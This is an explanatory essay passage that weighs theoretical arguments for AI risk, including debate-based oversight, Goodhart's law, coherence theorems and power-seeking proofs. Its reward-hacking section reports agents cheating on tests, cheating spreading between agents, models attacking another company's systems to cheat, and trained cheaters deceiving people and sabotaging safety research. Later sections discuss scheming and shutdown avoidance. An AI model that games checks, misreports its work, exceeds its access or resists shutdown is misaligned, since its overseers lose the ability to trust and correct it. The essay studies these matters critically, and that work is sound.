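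In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent with no help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

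That qualification matters because most of these experiments tested debaters who knew more than the judge. If the dispute is about a story the judge hasn't read, a debater can settle it by quoting the story. Proponents hope debate will also work when advanced AI debaters reason better than the judge, but a quotation can't settle a disagreement about reasoning.

In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but success fell in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger. The 2026 paper used debate to decide training rewards, which is closer to the original proposal. Weak judges saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's case, which helped them reward stronger models.

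*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports less encouraging results with people. After a debate, human judges' accuracy was 57.6 per cent, up from 41.3 per cent for their prior beliefs (p = 0.028), so they were still wrong more than two times in five. Weaker AI models did not correct their judgements. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, is no evidence of an effect (p = 1.0).

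The complexity analogy was therefore right about the direction of the effect for human judges, but only sometimes for AI judges. Even for that it deserves limited credit, since courts relied on opposing advocates long before anyone defined PSPACE. It gave no information about the size of the effect. In the theorem, optimal play always leads the judge to the right answer, whereas human judges' accuracy ranges from 58 to 88 per cent. The mathematics provides no way to predict where in that range a new kind of question will fall.

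## Goodhart's law and the optimisation of imperfect goals

Developers who train AI systems to win debates reward them for convincing the judge, which is not quite the same as being right. The judge's verdict is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Most training relies on proxies, such as user ratings in place of helpfulness and passing automated tests in place of working code.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the general form. Some universities, for instance, have rejected their best applicants to look more selective. An AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. Researchers call this *reward hacking*,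 which means that a system scores well in a way its developers did not intend.

People who apply Goodhart's law to AI risk go further, arguing that any goal developers give an AI system will be imperfect because nobody can write down everything people value. They argue that a more capable system will pursue that goal harder, widening the gap between it and what people value until the result is a disaster. Großmann cites theorems and experiments on Goodhart's law among his reasons for calling alignment unsolvable.

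### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that omit some of what people value. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes. People want more of each, but resources are limited. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and maximises that proxy.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of the revenue and engagement scores only. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, a total of 16, and no score can fall below zero. The total is highest, at 20, when every score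 is 5. The system may well pass through this state, since reaching it raises the proxy from 4 to 10. But the proxy can rise further, to about 14.1, if diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The theorem shows more generally that optimising the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever optimisation method the system uses. The main condition is that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or does more harm than good, which is typical when returns diminish. The proxy must also stay fixed while the system optimises it indefinitely.

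Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the conclusion changes if these last assumptions do. If the system leaves the omitted attributes as they are, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. People can also keep benefiting if they regularly update the proxy to cover what currently matters most, as long as the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than they can react. This works only if the system does not stop them from making those updates. Whether an advanced AI would try to stop them is a question about power-seeking, which the theorem does not cover. AI companies replace their models and training goals every few months, so the assumption that nobody ever corrects the goal does not describe current practice.

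### Proxies that cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. They proved that if a system can choose any policy, including policies that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy alike. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, apart from degenerate cases.

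"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply cleans or doesn't clean each room, the proxy is unhackable, because a higher score requires cleaning at least one more of the two counted rooms, which makes up for any loss of the kitchen. But if the robot can act at random, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic one day in ten is worth 1.1 rooms a day and scores 0.1. Cleaning only the attic, one day in five, scores higher, at 0.2, but is worth only 0.2 rooms a day.

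Training need not make the robot worse, because the highest score comes from cleaning both the attic and the bedroom every day, which is worth at least 2. The theorem guarantees that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that optimisation will move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", but still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of a baseline policy, such as typical human driving.

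### Why the errors matter

Neither theorem gives the odds that a particular proxy will fail. A simple model shows how much those odds depend on the proxy's errors. Suppose each possible output of an AI system has a true value, and its proxy score is that value plus an independent error. The true values and the errors each average zero.

If a proxy score is the sum of an output's true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2. Extreme values of a normal distribution are very rare, so a high score usually comes from a fairly good output with a fairly large error. A value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 4. A score of 10 implies an expected value of 5, so optimising for higher scores still increases the expected true value, even though the scores overstate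 it.

If the error has heavier tails but the same average and variance, extreme errors are more common. For example, if it follows Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, an error above 10 occurs about once in 5,000 draws, compared with less than once in 10²³ before. The expected true value then rises to about 1.5 at a score of 3, but falls to 1.3 at a score of 4, 0.4 at 10 and 0.04 at 100. Almost every very high score now results from a huge error, so choosing the output with such a score is hardly better than choosing at random.

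Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. When the error is independent of the value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected value returns to its average as the score grows. When the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. They call the first case "catastrophic", meaning only that optimising is no better than not optimising. With independent errors, selecting for high scores can't push the expected value below average, so this model does not describe an AI that causes harm.

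Errors that depend on the true value can be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For normal distributions, they found that the expected value at high scores is roughly the score multiplied by

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative if bad outputs tend to have flattering errors. As long as the value varies more than the error, the factor is positive and optimisation helps. But if *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the factor is −¼, and a score of 4 implies an expected value of −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which the expected value falls all the way to its minimum.

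Outputs with the same score can therefore be good, mediocre or worse than average, depending on the kind of error in the score. People who invoke Goodhart's law seldom specify which kind they expect.

Kwa and colleagues also studied the common safeguard of penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour, which developers hope will keep it where the proxy is accurate. With heavy-tailed scores, a model can keep this penalty small and still raise its average score by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. One output in a million with a score of ten million raises the average score by 10, while the average true value hardly changes. Training may not find such a policy, even though it exists.

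A reward model is a network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and found that the tails of the score distributions looked mostly light. If the models' errors were also independent, more optimisation should always have helped. An earlier experiment had shown that it does not always help, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent.

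### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as optimisation of a proxy continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used these as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

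The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the true reward closely followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started, and α and β depend on the proxy. According to this formula, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then matched results with *n* up to 60,000. This was a real advance prediction, although it came from fitting a curve and not from a theorem. The curves look much like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

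Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

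The experiment also answered questions the theorems had left open. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to reach its peak sooner. But they tested only two sizes of language model, and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

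Later results on the size of reward models are less encouraging. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the model. On average, they scored the good answer higher 68 to 84 per cent of the time, but one model did so only 21 per cent of the time for one type of exploit. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of exploit.

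### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI agents often exploit the tests that developers use to train and evaluate them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined tried to break the rules in AISI's cybersecurity tests. When AISI asked about these attempts, the models called them wrong less than half the time.

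Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

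Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

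One of Vaid's results closely matches Goodhart's original point, in that telling agents the measure was the target was apparently enough to make many of them cheat. When agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. In a comparison group that wasn't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Agents may also have copied a cheat because it showed them a working method, rather than because its acceptance made it seem permitted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The theorems give a reason to expect some agents to exploit a faulty test, but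 they do not predict that cheating will spread between agents or that one model will resist it completely.

### What the theory left open

If stronger optimisation makes things worse, we would expect more capable models to cheat more, but the evidence is mixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally increased with newer models. On one benchmark the rate rose from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 12.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper presents this as a description of the results, not a property of the models, because the rate also depends on which loopholes the tasks contain. AISI found no clear trend with capability. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that weaker models cheat more often when they are stuck, but that when stronger models cheat, they more often reach an answer that counts as correct.

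The argument is confused partly because it treats capability and optimisation pressure as the same thing. A model can become more capable because it is larger or has better data, without more training against an exploitable reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison within one model family in which a version with extra reinforcement learning cheated 13.9 per cent of the time and the version without it 0.6 per cent. This comparison fits the theory better than one between different companies' models, though it covers only one family and one benchmark.

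The theorems also don't establish whether fixes will work. In METR's 2025 tests, summarised in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model cheated 80 per cent of the time whether or not the prompt asked it not to, and 95 per cent of the time when asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended. By 2026 a different approach was more successful. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave eight models an explicit policy and a way to report faulty tasks, which together cut cheating from 23.6 to 5.3 per cent. Cheating fell to zero for all but two models, both Gemini. Rogero, who writes for an institute that campaigns for a halt to AI development, stresses that no fix has yet proved robust as capabilities grow.

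### How far the record supports the argument

This borrowed argument has done better than the forecasts based on undecidability or computational hardness. Its bridge assumptions are closer to the truth, because developers do optimise models against imperfect measures. Its basic forecast requires only one exploitable flaw that training or the model finds. The forecast could also have failed, since better models might have learned to do each task as intended, but they did not. The theorems deserve only some of the credit, because people had seen universities and game-playing programs exploit the measures used to judge them long before anyone proved a theorem about it.

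The main objection is that these examples do not support the catastrophic version of the argument. Most known cases involve cheating on tests, and the usual harm is a misleading result or a bad program. People who expect reward hacking to remain a manageable nuisance and people who expect it to end in disaster would both predict these cases, so the cases are weak evidence for either view over the other. Skalse and colleagues write that the claim that even slightly wrong rewards could be catastrophic "has yet to be rigorously established". Gao's curve also counts against the idea that optimising an imperfect goal is bad from the start, because a moderate amount of optimisation was better than none.

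Defenders of the stronger version have two good replies. First, stopping at the top of Gao's curve requires a separate measure of the true reward, which Gao and colleagues had because they built it into the experiment. Developers who can't check a system's work may see only the proxy, which keeps rising. Second, as AISI points out, the damage could grow even if models cheat no more often than they do now, because more capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Rogero also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

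These replies are good reasons for concern, but they rest on observations of particular models and on judgements about how well people can supervise future ones. The theorems show that an imperfect goal can lead to disaster if nobody corrects it, but it takes a separate argument to establish whether people will notice the problem in time and still be able to correct it.

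## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will maximise utility

An imperfect goal is dangerous when a system pursues it relentlessly, so people who fear this outcome need a reason to expect that advanced AI will maximise anything. The usual argument, which comes from economics, is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and that a very capable agent would not do that.

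### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms about preferences over lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability.

*Completeness* requires that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. *Independence* requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y, provided the other 70 per cent is the same in both lotteries. *Continuity* rules out infinite stakes. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.

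The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if someone could give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose a man likes Paris best, the seaside second and staying at home least, and we give Paris a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If he is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to the seaside and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Paris and a 30 per cent chance of home, the seaside has a utility of 0.7.

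*Coherence* here means having preferences of this kind. An agent can be coherent without calculating any utilities, as long as its preferences fit some set of numbers. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular agent will satisfy the axioms.

### Money pumps

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an artificial intelligence would care that a formalism is popular with academics. It answers that making choices that don't fit the formalism must involve "shooting yourself in the foot" in some way.

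A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, but sufficiently advanced AI won't choose them, so it will act as an expected utility maximiser. Many writers add that a maximiser would gather resources and resist being switched off, but this claim needs further arguments about power-seeking.

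The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with vanilla, then pays for strawberry, then chocolate, then vanilla again. It now has what it started with and is three cents poorer. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a *money pump*.

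This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the agent knows about all three offers, and the trader leaves after a refusal, the agent can see that accepting chocolate would lead it to pay for vanilla, which it likes less than strawberry. It therefore refuses the second offer and keeps the strawberry, having paid one cent for something it wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents with foresight, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives one for each of the four axioms.

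### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they depend on his argument for that axiom. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that this argument fails.

An agent that has to choose between two options will choose one even if its preferences are incomplete. It can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so it can't be an expected utility maximiser.

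Such an agent seems easy to exploit. Let A be the egg, B the album and A− the egg with a dollar less. The agent starts with A. It has no preference between A and B, so it might trade A for B. It also has no preference between B and A−, so it might then trade B for A−, which is worse than what it started with.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album. He proves that following this rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided it knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. The rule forbids B, which goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers B to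 C. But then C is also worse than A, and an agent with foresight would have kept A.

John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule, to trade only for something strictly better than what one has. This also blocks the trade that ends in A−, but it fails if an agent with A is first offered B in exchange, and would then be offered A+, a slightly better egg, for B. The agent refuses the first trade and never gets A+. Thornley's rule, as he words it, seems to allow this too, because an agent that keeps A at the first step has not yet turned down anything better. An agent can avoid both problems by comparing whole sequences of trades in advance, rejecting any that ends worse than another, and then sticking to its plan. This doesn't require it to fill the gaps in its preferences.

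Thornley also reviewed the results that people cite as coherence theorems. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, those of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey describe which preferences fit a utility function, and they do not concern exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments do show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences, as does a theorem by Richard Cox. The complete class theorem comes closest to a coherence theorem. It proves that the undominated policies are those that maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

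### What survives of the argument

One critic replied that Thornley's title was wrong, because the theorems are real and are about coherence. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, someone could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting because some voting systems fall outside their assumptions. The critic also doubted that anyone had made such a strong claim, since a powerful AI could break the axioms in one trivial situation that never arises. Thornley answered that this was a different objection, and that he was describing agents that nobody could exploit even in principle.

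The critic had also asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested a model trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, which would take the default whatever trade-off it was offered. The same commenter pointed out that assigning consistent values to everything takes a lot of effort, so a sensible agent might not bother. A third commenter noted that remembering every rejected option also takes resources, and these demands may determine which kind of agent training produces.

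Charlie Steiner made the more damaging point that Thornley's agent behaves more and more like an agent with complete preferences as it gains experience. The agent avoids the pump by remembering its past choices. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it will always refuse a slightly worse egg, which looks to an observer like a preference for the album. This is a good defence of the weaker claim that capable agents will look roughly coherent in situations they have often met. But their apparent utilities would depend on the order of the offers, and their apparent preferences would still have gaps wherever they had no experience.

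Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also concludes that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, but he thinks the way it fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah had granted that advanced AI would maximise expected utility but denied that anything follows about what it would do. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that gives a value of 1 to whatever the robot in fact does at each moment of history and 0 to everything else. Since any behaviour maximises some utility function, calling a system a utility maximiser doesn't show that it is dangerous.

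Shah holds that every agent fits a utility function, and Thornley holds that some do not. These claims seem to contradict each other because Shah and Thornley differ over what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are ice-cream flavours, an agent that pays to make a series of trades and ends up with the flavour it started with is wasting money. If outcomes are whole sequences of trades, the agent may just enjoy trading. The more finely someone describes outcomes, the easier it is to find a utility function that fits the agent, and the less that function helps predict what the agent will do.

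Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that coherence arguments can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argued that an agent that looks coherent from the outside can still face pressure to change. For example, an assistant might buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, and then accept a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. Some strange utility function fits this sequence, but if the assistant wants a good membership at a low price, it, its makers or its competitors have a reason to correct the mistake.

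Grace expects such corrections to be small. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue its original aims more effectively. She concludes that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour and "at least weakly toward risk". She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, though it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

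This is the most defensible version of the argument, and it relies much less on the theorem. Its main bridge assumption, which only evidence about real systems can support, is that an AI system has something inside it that works like preferences and a process that detects and resolves conflicts between them.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for preference cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. As models grew, the value they placed on a lottery also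 came closer to its expected utility. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results bear directly on transitivity and the expected utility formula, but they don't test completeness in Thornley's sense. Mazeika and colleagues treat completeness as decisiveness, meaning how confidently and consistently a model picks one option, and their prompt allows only the answers "A" and "B". A model with a preferential gap between the two options would still have to pick one.

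The choices also had no consequences for the models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between questions in 900 pairs and had to answer the ones it picked. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend reflects weaker models' tendency to choose an option by its position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, the trend almost disappeared when the most biased models were excluded. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging whether a trader could exploit a model, but a model does not acquire more consistent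 values just by ceasing to favour the first option.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the remaining inconsistency is just noise. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it had one ranking and the same kind of random noise affected every item, it would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four subjects, including jokes and moral dilemmas. All the models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

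They found that a mixture of several rankings often predicts the choices better than a single ranking. Such a mixture can produce cyclic preferences even if each ranking is coherent. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. A trader who offered it those swaps for a small fee would usually make money. The pattern varied between models, however. For Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough for three of the four subjects.

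Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached a more sceptical verdict with a different test. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 to win that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Mikaelson and colleagues judged only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario to be meaningfully coherent, and found no detectable trade-off in 26. Yet a model can satisfy every axiom without making trade-offs, either by always choosing 3 because it cares only about points or by never choosing 3 because it refuses to risk shutdown at any severity. The unstable choices they found in 45.8 per cent of combinations are better evidence of incoherence than the missing trade-offs.

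Expected utility theory also requires an agent's decisions to follow from its beliefs and preferences together. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then inferred how much weight each model would have to give each kind of mistake to best explain its decisions. Together with the models' stated probabilities, these weights correctly implied 61 to 82 per cent of the decisions. When the prompt included the model's own probability, the figure rose to between 85 and 100 per cent. But the best-fitting weights also changed and the models deferred less, whereas reminding an ideal maximiser of its own belief would change neither its weights nor its decisions.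 The weights that models reported when asked matched only 24 to 60 per cent of their decisions.

Even if a model ranks outcomes consistently, the ranking may have little influence on what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to get better work out of models by offering outcomes the models had ranked highly, and found no reliable effect.

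The studies support a limited version of the forecast. Larger models' stated choices are more transitive, as one would expect from the coherence argument. But nobody has shown that avoiding exploitation is the cause, and larger models could also be more consistent because they understand the questions better.

### Consistent failure and erratic failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in another sense, to mean the share of a model's total error that comes from *variance* rather than *bias*. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If its answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. They want to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

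In tests of science questions, programming and safety, this share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

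The commenter RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, though it hardly ever makes a mistake. He also complained that the Hot Mess paper assumes away models that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, answered that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. That is true if the model schemes during the tests, but one that behaved well until it had a real opportunity would add nothing to the measured error.

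The study compares a model's answers with the correct one, whereas the theorem's axioms concern how an agent's preferences fit with one another, so the study doesn't test the theorem's kind of coherence. Whether an agent gives the same answer to a physics question every time doesn't show whether its preferences are coherent or cyclic. The findings are still relevant to the forecast, since a system that loses track of its task over a long series of actions would struggle to carry out any long plan. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks in which they believed the training goal was right. They worry that where the goal is wrong, which is the case that concerns people who cite Goodhart's law, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

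### Agents that accept shutdown

The dispute over completeness affects how people might design a safe agent. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to build an AI that would let its operators switch it off. They modelled the agent with a utility function, which assumes complete preferences. Such an agent has a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown unless it values shutting down and continuing to run exactly equally. Soares and colleagues tried to balance the two utilities, but found no design that met all their requirements.

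A small change can upset an exact balance between running and shutting down. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to both. If it finds a way to raise the value of running to 11, it prefers to keep running and has a reason to disable the off switch. A preferential gap would remain after this change, just as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. In 2024 Thornley proposed training agents to have such a gap between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, while still preferring to do well for however long they run. Such an agent would not spend resources on controlling the switch, because doing so would leave it less to work with, whenever the shutdown came.

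If the original coherence argument were sound, this plan could not work, because any sufficiently capable agent would lose its gaps. Thornley shows that an agent can keep them without being exploitable. Steiner's and Grace's points remain practical worries, because experience or further training might close the gaps anyway.

Developers could use Thornley's test to look for gaps in a model's preferences. They would find two options that the model has no settled preference between, improve one, and see whether its choices shift. A noisy model with complete preferences would also barely react to a very small improvement, so the test would need a series of larger ones.

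## Power-seeking theorems and arguments that count possible goals

An expected utility maximiser could have any goal, including sitting still, so coherence alone would not make an AI system dangerous. People who expect danger usually add *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources or survival. Stephen Omohundro argued for it informally in 2008, as did Nick Bostrom in 2012. Researchers have since tried to prove versions of it, mostly by counting possible goals and showing that most of them would lead an agent to seek power.

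### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known proof. In its model, the world is a finite set of states, and each action moves the agent to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

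In the power-seeking theorems, a state's power is the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state offers no choice, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. With ten such states to choose from, the average is 10/11.

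This definition of power doesn't guarantee that moving to a more powerful state is optimal. In one of the paper's examples, moving to a state with power 3/4 instead of one with power 2/3 is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### Ten cases out of eleven

The word "most" has a special meaning in these theorems. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and rearranging those numbers among the states in every possible way gives a list of reward functions. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, on every such list, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second.

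Suppose an agent must choose once between shutdown and ten other outcomes, and the eleven rewards are all different. There are 39,916,800 ways to assign the rewards to the outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 3,628,800 of them, or one in eleven. In the rest, an optimal agent avoids shutdown.

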